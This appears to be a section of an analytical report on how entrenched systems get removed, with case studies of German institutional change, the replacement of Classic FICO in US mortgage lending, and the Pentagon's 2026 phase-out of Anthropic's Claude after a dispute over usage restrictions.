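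Parallel decline does not prove this mechanism, however, because five sectors could weaken together under the same pressures even if they had very little effect on one another. In the dialogue, the economist Robert Boyer lists several competing explanations of the German changes, including fiercer competition in the single European market and the arrival of international investment funds, and concludes that the same evidence seems to support all of them. Better evidence for Amable's view would be a case in which one institution changed for a reason specific to it and the institutions linked to it then deteriorated.

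### Were the institutions ever tightly linked?

Wood, Deeg and Wilkinson (2014), in *The Rise and Fall of Complementarity and National Institutional Orders*, argue that institutions are less closely coupled than scholars commonly believe, so one area can change radically while others stay largely unchanged. Germany's surviving job protection and lack of takeovers fit this view. Wood and colleagues also suggest that coupling varies between countries. Where institutions are dense and closely coordinated, each one is harder to change, but a change that does get through is more likely to set off others. Looser systems are easier to change piece by piece, but a single reform seldom transforms the whole system.

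The dialogue gives examples of people keeping supposedly incompatible institutions working together. Large German firms began to put shareholders' returns first while employees still sat on their boards. Boyer suggests that early retirement made this possible, because older workers could leave on decent terms when a firm cut jobs. Streeck notes that when the government stopped funding early retirement, employers and unions paid for it themselves through collective agreements. Denmark combined weak protection against dismissal with strong unions by offering generous unemployment benefits and penalising people who refused work. In each case people found a substitute for what was missing, and the *removal cost* was lower than a fixed list of institutions would have suggested.

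Such links are harder to measure than to describe. Deeg (2005), in *Complementarity and institutional change*, concludes that the effect of complementarities on institutional change is difficult to assess and ambiguous in most instances. Deeg (2007) takes up the problem of measuring their strength. Part of the difficulty, according to Jackson, is that a change in one institution may make another perform worse without causing anyone to alter it. Hall and Gingerich's regression concerns the effect on performance, but a theory of persistence or collapse needs the effect on whether institutions change. Streeck adds in *Taking uncertainty seriously* that institutions are vaguely defined and constantly shifting, so even the people inside them cannot be sure when two of them are complementary.

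Critics also call the theory functionalist, meaning that it explains why an institution exists by the benefits it brings. Streeck objects that the economic effects of decisions about institutions take years to appear, and that the people making those decisions may care more about social peace than about growth. If so, a good fit between institutions doesn't guarantee that anyone will maintain it.

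Hall accepts most of this but denies that it damages the theory. In the dialogue he agrees that politics decides which institutions a country gets, and that quite different institutions can often do the same job. But he insists that people in politics notice how institutions affect one another. He cites Swedish employers, who supported universal pensions partly because these suited how they already bargained over wages. In his review, Hall calls Streeck's version of the theory a "crude caricature" and says its defenders never denied the points Streeck raises.

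Hall and Gingerich, who defended the theory, expected coordinated economies to liberalise, but more slowly than others, because workers and owners who had invested in one industry would join forces to defend it. Their comparison of the 1980s with the 1990s and early 2000s supports this forecast. The share of workers covered by collective agreements fell from 58% to 48% in the liberal economies and from 76% to 75% in the coordinated ones. But group averages can hide large changes in individual countries. Over roughly the same years, coverage by industry-wide agreements fell sharply in Germany, the country at the centre of the theory.

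### What Germany implies for claims of permanence

German institutions seem to have raised the returns to one another, yet a good part of them eroded within about fifteen years. This suggests that AI arrangements in finance, administration, education and defence would not necessarily last just because they reinforced one another in the same way. The case for permanence also needs the premise that users cannot profitably leave one at a time or by degrees. The four-domain example assumed this by treating each domain as a single body that either kept AI or gave it up. A German industry consisted of many separate firms, and each could quit its association and keep its works council. According to Wood and colleagues, some people stayed but followed the rules as little as they could until enough others felt the same way to challenge the rules openly. Schools and banks could withdraw from AI in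 similarly small steps, though this would be harder for an army under one command.

The German precedent is less encouraging for people who want to remove AI on purpose. The old system eroded because individual firms found it cheaper or more convenient to leave, and the unions and associations that tried to keep them in lost. If AI saves its users money, their individual decisions will tend to increase its use, and anyone who tries to organise a return to unaided work will be in the unions' position. Hall complains that Streeck never settles whether an economy that has lost its coordination can get it back. This matters for AI because a *coordinated change* depends on the kind of collective discipline that German associations lost.

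## The FICO score in US mortgage lending

Classic FICO, the credit score long used for most American mortgages, is a statistical formula that predates modern AI, but it is a useful case because its replacement is unusually well documented. Mortgage companies had built their prices, insurance and bonds around this one score, and when the regulator proposed replacing it, many wrote to explain what they would have to change.

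The score is a number from 300 to 850 that ranks people by how likely they are to repay on time. The company FICO writes the formula, and the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, apply it to their own records of people's debts and payments. "Classic FICO" means three old versions of the score, one for each bureau. Since 1995, FICO has supplied Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of the American mortgage market, and both companies have required these versions since 2004.

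### Who relied on the score

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into bonds and guarantee the bonds for a fee. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates both companies and has controlled them as conservator since 2008. FHFA's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2017) described who used the FICO score and what each user would have to change to adopt another score. Letters from the industry added detail and covered the rating agencies, which FHFA had largely left out.

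| Who | What they used the score for | What a new score would require |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders | Eligibility, loan prices, their own lending rules | New systems and retested models |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Minimum scores, upfront fees, reports to investors | New software, fee tables and disclosures |
| Firms that merge the three bureaus' reports | Delivering scores to lenders | New software |
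| Mortgage insurers | Premiums, and how much capital to hold | New pricing models, and new filings with state regulators |
| Bond investors | Forecasts of early repayment and default | New forecasting models, tested on past loans |
| Rating agencies | Default models for mortgage bonds | New models, reviewed by regulators in several countries |

Some of these links were quite close. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac require some protection against losses, usually insurance, when a loan exceeds 80% of the home's value. The insurers set premiums partly by the borrower's FICO score, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used the same score in their rules for how much capital the insurers needed for each loan. The insurers also bought reinsurance under contracts that often based the price on the score.

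Bond investors also relied on the FICO score, though less obviously. Much of the trading in mortgage bonds happens before buyers know which mortgages a bond will contain, so it depends on the bonds being very similar. Investors later use the disclosed scores to forecast how soon borrowers will repay, which affects what the bonds are worth.

FHFA warned that a 620 from one model need not mean the same risk as a 620 from another, and that adding or subtracting a fixed number of points would not fix this because the models rank people differently. A person whose only credit was a three-month-old card would get a score from VantageScore, FICO's main rival, but not from FICO.

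Fannie Mae needed the score less than its partners did. Its underwriting software checked that borrowers met the minimum score, but then assessed their risk from their credit reports and other information. Freddie Mac's software used the score as one of several inputs. Both programs could assess people who had no score, but both companies still required a Classic FICO score for every borrower who had one.

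### Why a lender gained nothing by changing alone

In 2017, a lender that preferred VantageScore, which the three credit bureaus had launched together in 2006, could easily have bought it. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted only Classic FICO, so the lender would still have needed a Classic FICO score for every loan it hoped to sell them.

Selling loans to other buyers would hardly have helped lenders. In *Credit Score Request For Input*, a consultant's letter to FHFA, Whalen (2018) reported that virtually all home loans and mortgage bonds on the market relied on Classic FICO. Whalen expected investors to pay less for loans made on VantageScore, and thought it absurd that lenders could choose a score without regard to investors' preferences. A lender that used different scores for different buyers would also have had to run two sets of procedures and pay for a second score, without receiving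 more for its loans.

In other kinds of lending, companies mixed credit scores freely. VantageScore told FHFA that more than 2,200 lenders had used over 6 billion of its scores in a year, citing a study by the consultancy Oliver Wyman. JPMorgan Chase (2018) wrote that its lines of business might use different scores, including some it had developed itself. Mortgages accounted for only 3–5% of the use of credit scores in consumer finance. VantageScore was therefore widely used, often by companies that also made mortgages, and was missing mainly from mortgage lending, where a chain of other firms had built on Classic FICO. This comparison cannot separate the effect of that chain from that of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's rule, because only the mortgage market had both.

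It would also have been hard for Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac to change scores alone. Industry groups all told FHFA that the two should adopt the same score on the same timetable. JPMorgan Chase added that a change would cost even more if it put the two companies out of step with government mortgage programmes.

The FICO score was partly a shared standard of the kind that creates network effects. U.S. Mortgage Insurers (2018), the insurers' trade group, called a single scoring system a "common language". But the score also connected a lender's credit check to different arrangements, such as an insurer's premium table and an investor's repayment forecast. Each of these worked better if lenders supplied the score it was built on. This fits the definition of complementarity, although nearly all the links are within finance. Public bodies are involved mainly as regulators, which approve insurers'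 premiums and review the default models of banks and rating agencies, and through federal loan programmes that set their own minimum scores.

### From the first review to the new scores

FHFA and the two companies began work on a replacement in 2014. In December 2017 FHFA called an update desirable, but also reported that tests had found "only marginal benefits", since the companies' own software predicted defaults better than any outside score did. It asked for views on four options:

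- one new score for every loan;
- two new scores on every loan;
- a choice between two scores, with each lender bound to its choice for a period such as a year;
- a main score, with a second one for borrowers whom the first could not score.

Before FHFA could decide, Congress passed the Credit Score Competition Act as part of a 2018 banking law, requiring FHFA to create a process for validating new scores. FHFA stopped its own review in July 2018 to concentrate on that process. In August 2019 it issued a rule, *Validation and Approval of Credit Score Models*, which covers, among other things, a model's record of predicting defaults. On 24 October 2022 FHFA approved two models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. Both consider how a borrower's balances have changed over time and count rent payments when the bureaus have them.

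The 2022 plan called for lenders to deliver both scores with every loan, but it was repeatedly delayed. HousingWire's *2025 Housing Market Forecast* gives the original target as early 2024 and attributes the delay to concerns from the industry and Congress. The next target was the end of 2025, but FHFA withdrew it in January 2025 without setting another.

One cause of delay was that outsiders could not compare the scores on past loans. SIFMA's *Use of Alternative Credit Scores in GSE Underwriting* (2018), a letter from the securities industry's association, said this data had been the association's most important request since 2015. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac published past VantageScore 4.0 scores for tens of millions of loans in July 2024. They did not reach terms with FICO to publish the equivalent for FICO 10T until December 2025, and those scores came out in July 2026. The lack of data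 from FICO therefore delayed FICO 10T, the successor to its existing score.

In July 2025 FHFA replaced the plan with a simpler one, under which a lender could use either Classic FICO or VantageScore 4.0 for each loan. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026) shows that the new plan changed little for everyone else. Lenders still obtained reports from all three bureaus and used the same method to pick one score from several. They delivered it in the existing data format, with a code to mark loans that used the new model. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac postponed the format that could carry several scores.

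The first loans came under a limited rollout announced in April 2026, which included 21 lenders, according to the Mortgage Bankers Association's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*. On 9 September FHFA opened VantageScore 4.0 to all approved lenders. On 30 September Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aligned their upfront fees, so that a given score carried the same fee under either model.

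VantageScore 4.0 took almost four years to go from approval to general availability, and FICO 10T will take nearly six if it keeps to schedule. The journalist Liezel Once (2026) reports in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T* that pilot lenders should deliver the first loans in December 2027, with a limited rollout in April 2028 and broad use that September. Before then, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac must update their underwriting software, delivery systems, pricing and capital rules for insurers. The list is much the same as in 2017, even though the new score comes from the same company as the old one.

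### What the companies expected it to cost

FHFA said in 2017 that the whole industry would bear costs and that borrowers might end up paying some of them, but gave no figure. It estimated that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would need 12 to 18 months and the rest of the industry at least 12 to 24. The Mortgage Bankers Association's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2018) asked for 12 months' notice, and preferably 18. U.S. Mortgage Insurers wanted at least 24.

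Whalen gave the only large cost estimates. He thought each major rating agency would spend many millions of dollars on new models and on getting regulators to review them. Banks that held mortgage bonds would have to rebuild their default models and have supervisors approve them, which he thought would cost "tens if not hundreds of millions of dollars" and could take years. He opposed the change and showed no calculations, so these figures are little more than informed guesses.

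Other companies declined to estimate the cost. U.S. Mortgage Insurers thought an accurate prediction was difficult, if not impossible, before anyone knew the details. JPMorgan Chase expected to spend several years changing its servicing systems and retesting its models, and said many of the costs would emerge only along the way. Without a total, there is no way to compare the *removal cost* with the *switching cost*. But many of the people who would pay had no say in which score lenders used. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could have budgeted accurately for their own software and still have missed the cost of the insurers' refiled premiums and the rating agencies' new models. The Housing Policy Council's *Credit Score Request for Input* (2018) similarly asked FHFA to weigh costs and benefits for the full marketplace.

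The letters also distinguish the costs of replacing the score from the costs of using two. U.S. Mortgage Insurers thought moving to one newer and presumably more predictive score was worth the trouble, but it worried about a system with several scores, in which every insurer would need a second set of premiums and the capital rules would need a second set of tables. SIFMA rejected any option that mixed scores within a bond, because investors would have to build models that handled both. JPMorgan Chase opposed letting lenders choose the score. FHFA's 2025 plan let them choose for every loan, without even the fixed period the agency had suggested in 2017. FHFA, which had the authority, therefore ordered the *coordinated change* over the stated objections of several groups the change affected.

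### How quickly lenders moved

Lenders used VantageScore 4.0 for 5% of securitised mortgages in September 2026 and more than 20% in October, according to the company's own figures. *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the value of these loans delivered to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac rose from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion, while total mortgage volume fell by 29%. This growth came within about six months of the first limited rollout, which followed more than a decade of preparation.

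The largest lenders had started earlier. Finkelstein (2026) reports in *UWM, Rocket drive early VantageScore 4.0 adoption, others lag* that on 14 August, more than 30% of the loans that United Wholesale Mortgage and Rocket each sent to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac used the new score. Fannie Mae reported that 37% of the conventional applications in its software in September included a VantageScore 4.0, but this overstates use because lenders can obtain both scores and deliver the loan with either. A mortgage takes weeks to go from application to bond, so the October jump was probably due more to the summer's rollout than to the equal fees that took effect on the last day of September.

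The speed resembles the tipping point in the four-domain example, but lenders had a simpler motive. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge lower upfront fees for higher scores, and lenders could now pick whichever score was higher. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage told the trade press that the company had seen many borrowers with, for example, a FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708, a difference that could save them thousands of dollars. On a $300,000 loan, lowering the fee by one percentage point saves $3,000. Once Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted both scores, a lender could get this benefit even if no other lender used VantageScore.

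Letting lenders choose between the scores costs Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac money. If one borrower has a FICO score of 660 and a VantageScore of 700, and an equally risky borrower has the reverse, the pair average 680 under either score alone. If the lender picks the higher score each time, both count as 700, and Fannie Mae collects fees as though both were safer than they are. FHFA warned of this in 2017. The actuarial firm Milliman expects Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to raise their fees to make up the loss, and investors to adjust their prices for the added uncertainty. Borrowers who benefit from the new score may therefore do so partly at the expense of others. Rapid adoption shows that lenders gained from the choice, but it is weaker evidence that the market as a whole did.

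Adoption has been much more cautious in the private market, where neither company guarantees the bonds and FHFA cannot set the rules. *S&P prepping for new scores' move to private-label RMBS* (Sinnock, 2026) reports that loans with new scores have gone into private bonds, but typically with a Classic FICO score alongside. *As new credit score models hit RMBS, investors want performance data* (Nunes, 2026) reports that the rating agency Fitch said it could rate pools in which alternative scores made up 10% or less. The Structured Finance Association's *SFA Letter to FHFA on Credit Scores* (2025), written for companies that create and buy such bonds, had suggested that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also report a Classic FICO score for every loan made using a new score, and pay for this for at least two years, so that investors could learn how the old and new scores relate.

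The theory predicts this contrast, since lenders moved fast where one body could change the rules and slowly where nobody could. But private investors also have more at stake because they bear the losses when borrowers default, so they would want evidence on a new score even if every other buyer had already accepted it.

### Other explanations

*Lobbying* took place. FHFA's list of the 115 comments it received in 2018 includes FICO, VantageScore, all three credit bureaus and members of both houses of Congress. FICO had a profitable position to defend, but the bureaus jointly own VantageScore and also sell the data behind both scores, so both sides had a financial interest. Lobbying for FICO does not explain why insurers and bond dealers, who had no evident stake in the company, asked year after year for past data, one consistent score and time to prepare. Politics seems to have affected the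 timing. In March 2025 trade groups were still asking for a cost-benefit analysis before any switch, and four months later FHFA, under its new director, William Pulte, ordered its simpler plan.

A *legal mandate* explains more. Lenders stayed with Classic FICO because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the main buyers of their loans, accepted nothing else, and lenders switched soon after that rule changed. But the rule was the two companies' own purchasing policy, and FHFA had authority over it throughout, so a legal mandate does not explain why FHFA kept a rule it had called out of date. The 2018 Act did not end the arrangement and may have prolonged it, because FHFA dropped a decision it had planned for that year in order to write the new process.

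*Caution over risk* is the most plausible rival explanation for the early years. Classic FICO still predicted defaults reasonably well in 2017, and the alternatives under review were only slightly more accurate. JPMorgan Chase concluded that the gain did not justify the expense. If that was right, the score lasted because replacing it was not worthwhile, not because it was entrenched. SIFMA suggested waiting until the new models had been through a full economic cycle. This explanation weakens after October 2022, when FHFA approved two models it considered more predictive. From then on, the delay came mostly from the need for data and the work of preparing the rest of the mortgage chain.

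The new score's lower price helps explain the rush, but not the long wait before it. Equifax has promised to keep VantageScore 4.0 at $1 through 2027. An opinion piece in National Mortgage News put FICO's royalties at about $15 on a three-bureau report that costs $80 to $100. The savings on each mortgage are small, but VantageScore estimates that full adoption could save the market nearly $1 billion in the first year. Before 2026, however, lenders could not have used a cheaper score for loans they sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

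Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's rule kept lenders on Classic FICO, and FHFA was slow to change that rule because insurers, investors and rating agencies also depended on the score. Companies had reason to exaggerate their 2018 cost estimates, and FHFA then designed a change that spared them much of the work, so the measured cost of removing Classic FICO might have been considerably lower than their letters suggested.

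### A new score for the same function

Nobody in this dispute proposed to stop scoring borrowers. FHFA's four options differed only in which scores lenders would use and how many. In the 2026 change, some lenders replaced one vendor's formula with another's, and both formulas use data from the same three bureaus. In the terms used for AI, these lenders changed the supplier and the system but kept the function. Classic FICO also remains in use. As of October 2026, it was still acceptable for every loan, and FHFA's *Credit Scores* (2026) said the agency would eventually retire it but had set no date.

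Replacing one score with a close substitute took about twelve years from the first review to general use, even though it involved a single industry and a regulator that controlled the two main buyers. Banks now also use modern AI in lending. A body that wanted to end such a use altogether could not offer insurers and investors another number on the same scale. It would have to persuade them to work without one, or provide a *fallback* that produced something they could use. The twelve years are therefore a rough lower bound on how long that might take.

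## The US military's removal of Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department took a little over six months to move most of its classified work off Claude, the AI model it had relied on. American mortgage lenders, by contrast, waited about twelve years for a second credit score. Claude is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code on request, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. The department gave Claude up because it disagreed with Anthropic about what the military could do with the model. Many users in the department wanted to keep Claude, so the case is a good test of how hard it is to remove a supplier whose product works.

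### The contract and the dispute

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision...* (Vincent, 2026), Claude was the first leading AI model to run on the government's classified networks, which it reached through the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business.

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of what followed. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. In August the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government, arranged to supply Claude to all three branches of government.

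Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits, because it could not see what the military asked Claude to do and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had it.

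In autumn 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on the military's use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. The department argued that a private company should have no veto over lawful military operations.

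On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had many other vendors. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries. He also said that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems.

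Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. The court in San Francisco blocked the orders on 26 March and ruled on 27 August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the designation under the other law, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models might shut down in the middle of an operation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree.

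The lawsuits mattered a great deal to Anthropic but had little effect on the removal. The San Francisco court said from the start that its injunction did not require the department to use Claude or stop it from moving to other providers. By the time the appeals court ruled, the department had moved most of its work.

### What people had built around Claude

In February Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*. In March, Air Force Times carried a Reuters report on what had developed around Claude by then.

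The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for analysing intelligence and planning strikes. It used many prompts and workflows (automated sequences of tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One source told Reuters that Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of its software. Palantir's Maven-related contracts with the department and other security agencies could be worth more than $1 billion.

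Military developers had also built their own agents (programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps) to search very large amounts of data. They expected to lose these agents when they changed models. Other staff used Claude Code to write ordinary software.

Any new model also needed security approval. The cloud companies and the department test each version of Claude before the military may use it in operations, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and people. A replacement would have to pass similar tests before handling classified material.

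Contractors had built Claude into their products and used it in their offices. The department ordered them to report how much they relied on it and to begin phasing it out. Capital Brief reported in early March that defence start-ups were already replacing Claude, and that people expected Lockheed Martin to do the same. Trade associations told the San Francisco court that their members had seen contracts terminated and workflows disrupted. Some members had to re-engineer what they sold to the government because it contained work done with Claude.

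Most of this is *switching cost* in the ordinary sense, since the department and its suppliers had fitted their software to one model and had to fit it to another. The contractors' troubles look more like the links between institutions that the theory describes, but much of the trouble came from Hegseth's order, which forbade contractors to deal with Anthropic even in work unrelated to the military. A firm that used Claude to write its internal software had to consider giving it up to protect its government contracts, even though that software would have worked equally well whichever model the military used. The theory concerns the losses a firm would have suffered if the military had dropped Claude but left everyone else free to keep it. Those losses were probably much smaller, and nobody has separated them from the effects of the ban.

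Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, although its military contract was worth at most $200 million. Axios put the company's annual revenue at $14 billion in February. The main threats to revenue were the ban on contractors, the damage to the company's reputation and the nervousness of other customers, more than a hundred of whom contacted Anthropic about the orders. An official who only wanted to change models would not have put at risk most of the billions Anthropic feared losing.

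### Civilian agencies stopped at once

The president gave the Defense Department six months to stop using Anthropic's technology because it was already embedded in military platforms (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Most other agencies had to stop immediately, and the records the government gave the San Francisco court show how quickly they acted.

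| Date in 2026 | Agency | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on its USAi service |
| 27 February | Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| 28 February | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorise Claude |
| 2 March | Health and Human Services | Told staff to work out what depended on Claude and find alternatives |
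| 2 March | Treasury | Announced the end of all use, and had removed the models by the end of the week |
| 3 March | Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| Early March | Commerce | Removed Anthropic's products from the systems of several offices |

FHFA, the housing regulator in the credit-score case, announced the end of its use of Anthropic's products in a post on X.

Civilian agencies probably found it easier to remove Claude because they had built less on it. GSA's government-wide agreement was only six months old, and much of what agencies switched off was a general-purpose assistant that staff could replace with another or do without for a while. An assistant used to draft letters is easier to withdraw than one that feeds a targeting platform. At Health and Human Services, though, managers asked staff to look for dependencies at about the same time as they turned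 the service off, so they could not have known how disruptive the removal would be when they decided on it.

The agencies' quick exit shows that they obeyed the orders, but it is weaker evidence of what they lost. The injunction of 26 March lifted the orders after four weeks, which left little time for harm to become visible. The National Nuclear Security Administration did tell teams to pause work it funded wherever they used Anthropic's models, which delayed that work. One of Anthropic's partners moved to a competing model to keep serving a Food and Drug Administration contract. However, the chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters that the agency would phase the models out slowly, hoping that the government and Anthropic would settle first.

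That was a reasonable bet at the time. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering and its main negotiator, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here." The government also kept working with the company on other things. In April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, began deploying Anthropic's newer model Mythos while the department was removing another Anthropic model.

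### The forecasts and the outcome

Officials and contractors expected the removal to be slow and difficult. In February a senior Pentagon official told Axios that disentangling the military from Claude would be an "enormous pain". A senior administration official said rival models were "just behind" in specialised government uses. In March one contractor told Reuters that recertifying the systems that ran on Claude could take months. Joe Saunders, whose company RunSafe Security works for the government, thought certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one.

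Users had their own reasons to delay. One contractor said that career IT staff hated the decision to remove Claude because they had only just made military operators comfortable with AI. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows. The military kept using Claude in the conflict with Iran after the blacklisting.

On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A month later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" and that the change had had no operational impact (Stan 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced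 Anthropic's AI*).

If these statements are right, the department finished in about seven months, weeks after its 180-day limit would have expired on 1 September. The contractor who spoke of months was about right, and the estimate of 12 to 18 months was too long, at least for most of the work.

Both men had an interest in reporting success. Michael had negotiated for the department and written the memorandum that justified the designation. Sankar's company runs Maven, and he attributes its commercial growth to how easily customers can switch models. Michael also did not say whether his 90% figure referred to systems, users or tasks, and the remaining 10% may have included the hardest cases.

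*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) said in late October that it was still unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement for Claude. That doubt is reasonable, but the two reports it cites for the military's struggle to remove Claude date from March, and later statements by Michael and Sankar directly contradict them. The military had probably moved nearly all of its classified work off Claude by October, but nobody outside the department and its contractors appears to have checked how well the replacements perform.

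Several things probably made the removal faster than insiders expected:

- Saunders was describing a new system in place of an old one, whereas Palantir kept Maven and changed the model inside it, which should leave much less to certify.
- The department approves AI systems for its own use, so the people who wanted the change also had authority over its slowest step. A mortgage insurer that needed state regulators to approve its new premiums had no such control.
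- Rival companies already had contracts with the military, and in February the Pentagon was already planning to put Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, on classified networks.
- The rivals' models improved. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok far faster than either.
- AI coding tools, which make it cheaper to rewrite software, may have shortened the rebuilding.

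The improvement in rival models makes this case harder to compare with others. The same order would have been more disruptive in 2025, when no other leading model ran on the department's classified networks. The disruption of leaving Claude therefore can't be separated from the benefit of moving to models newer than those the department's users had compared with Claude in March.

### What users lost

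Staff described losses during the removal. An official told Reuters in March that people were using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do some of Claude's former tasks by hand, including searching large datasets. Another senior official said developers were frustrated to lose Claude Code, but thought they should not have relied on a single tool. One contractor said Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question.

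Excel is a small example of a *fallback*. Staff could still do the task, more slowly, because they had the data and a general-purpose program, and some of them remembered how to search without AI. Claude had been on classified networks for only about two years, so most of the people who remembered were probably still in their posts.

These reports come from the first weeks of the phase-out, when users had lost Claude and did not yet have a good substitute. They are compatible with Sankar's claim that there was no operational impact by October, because users can lose many hours without any mission failing. Nobody has published a total for the hours lost, the software rebuilt or the systems recertified, so the actual burden on the military can't be compared with the forecasts.

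A complaint from September was mostly about what the government had not yet built, though it seems to show a much larger and more lasting loss from removing Claude. An official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home, on a personal subscription, achieved as much as four hours on government systems. Little of that difference came from removing Claude. The official was comparing Claude with GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI portal, and blamed the portal's limits. Other software could not call its models, and the official could not build agents on it or use it inside an inbox. Anthropic and the department had discussed putting Claude on the portal, but that negotiation broke down.

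### The supplier left and the function stayed

The department removed Anthropic and kept using AI for the same tasks. Sankar said the replacements include models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models with publicly downloadable weights, such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that users who build applications choose among them. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that on 31 August the department added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini.

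Smaller companies gained too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes generals and investors calling defence start-ups that had struggled to get their attention. The head of Second Front, which helps other companies meet the Pentagon's security requirements, reported a "massive increase in demand" to get AI into service after the designation.

The worked example with four domains predicts this result, since changing to an equally good supplier leaves the links between domains intact. Such a change is easier with a language model than with a credit score. Insurers needed new premium tables for a new score, but an officer can read an intelligence summary the same way whether Claude or ChatGPT wrote it. Most of what people had tuned to Claude, such as prompts and agents, was on the military's side of the exchange, where one authority could order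 everyone to change it.

Michael said the military's real mistake had been to rely on a single model, whoever made it. In the terms used here, the department had an internal problem of *common dependence*, and it largely solved this by adding suppliers. But having more suppliers also makes the military's use of AI harder to interrupt. In February, Anthropic could have removed the only leading model from the classified networks by withdrawing. By October, the military could lose any one of its model suppliers and continue with the others, and more companies had a financial reason to defend military AI.

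Palantir remained a supplier throughout. Toh and Mullins note that taxpayers funded Maven's development, but Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military. Maven holds both the data and the tools that turn it into targeting recommendations, so replacing Palantir would probably be much harder than replacing the model inside its software. The quick removal of Claude is therefore evidence that one component of military AI can be replaced easily, but not that the whole system can.

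Project Maven had lost a supplier before. Google was its main industry partner after the launch in 2017, but withdrew a year later when thousands of its employees protested, and Palantir took over the contract. The military kept using AI to find targets after Google chose to leave, and it did the same after forcing out Claude in 2026.

Because other models replaced Claude, it is also unclear from this case whether other domains had come to depend on military AI. No bank or school is known to have changed its practices because the army stopped using Claude. There may have been no such dependence, or it may have survived because the army still used AI. To tell these apart, someone would have to observe a military that stopped using AI for a task altogether.

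### Could the Pentagon have banned the function?

Nobody in authority proposed removing all language models from military work, though some people close to that work had doubts about them. Retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan wrote during the dispute that such models were "not ready for prime time in national security settings". The Claude case offers only indirect evidence about whether such a ban would have been possible.

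Sankar gave the most specific estimate of what AI contributes. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. But he sells the system, and his estimate covers only speed, not how well the strikes were chosen. It also covers AI in general. Maven was in use for years before it contained a language model, so a ban on language models alone would have given up only part of the gain.

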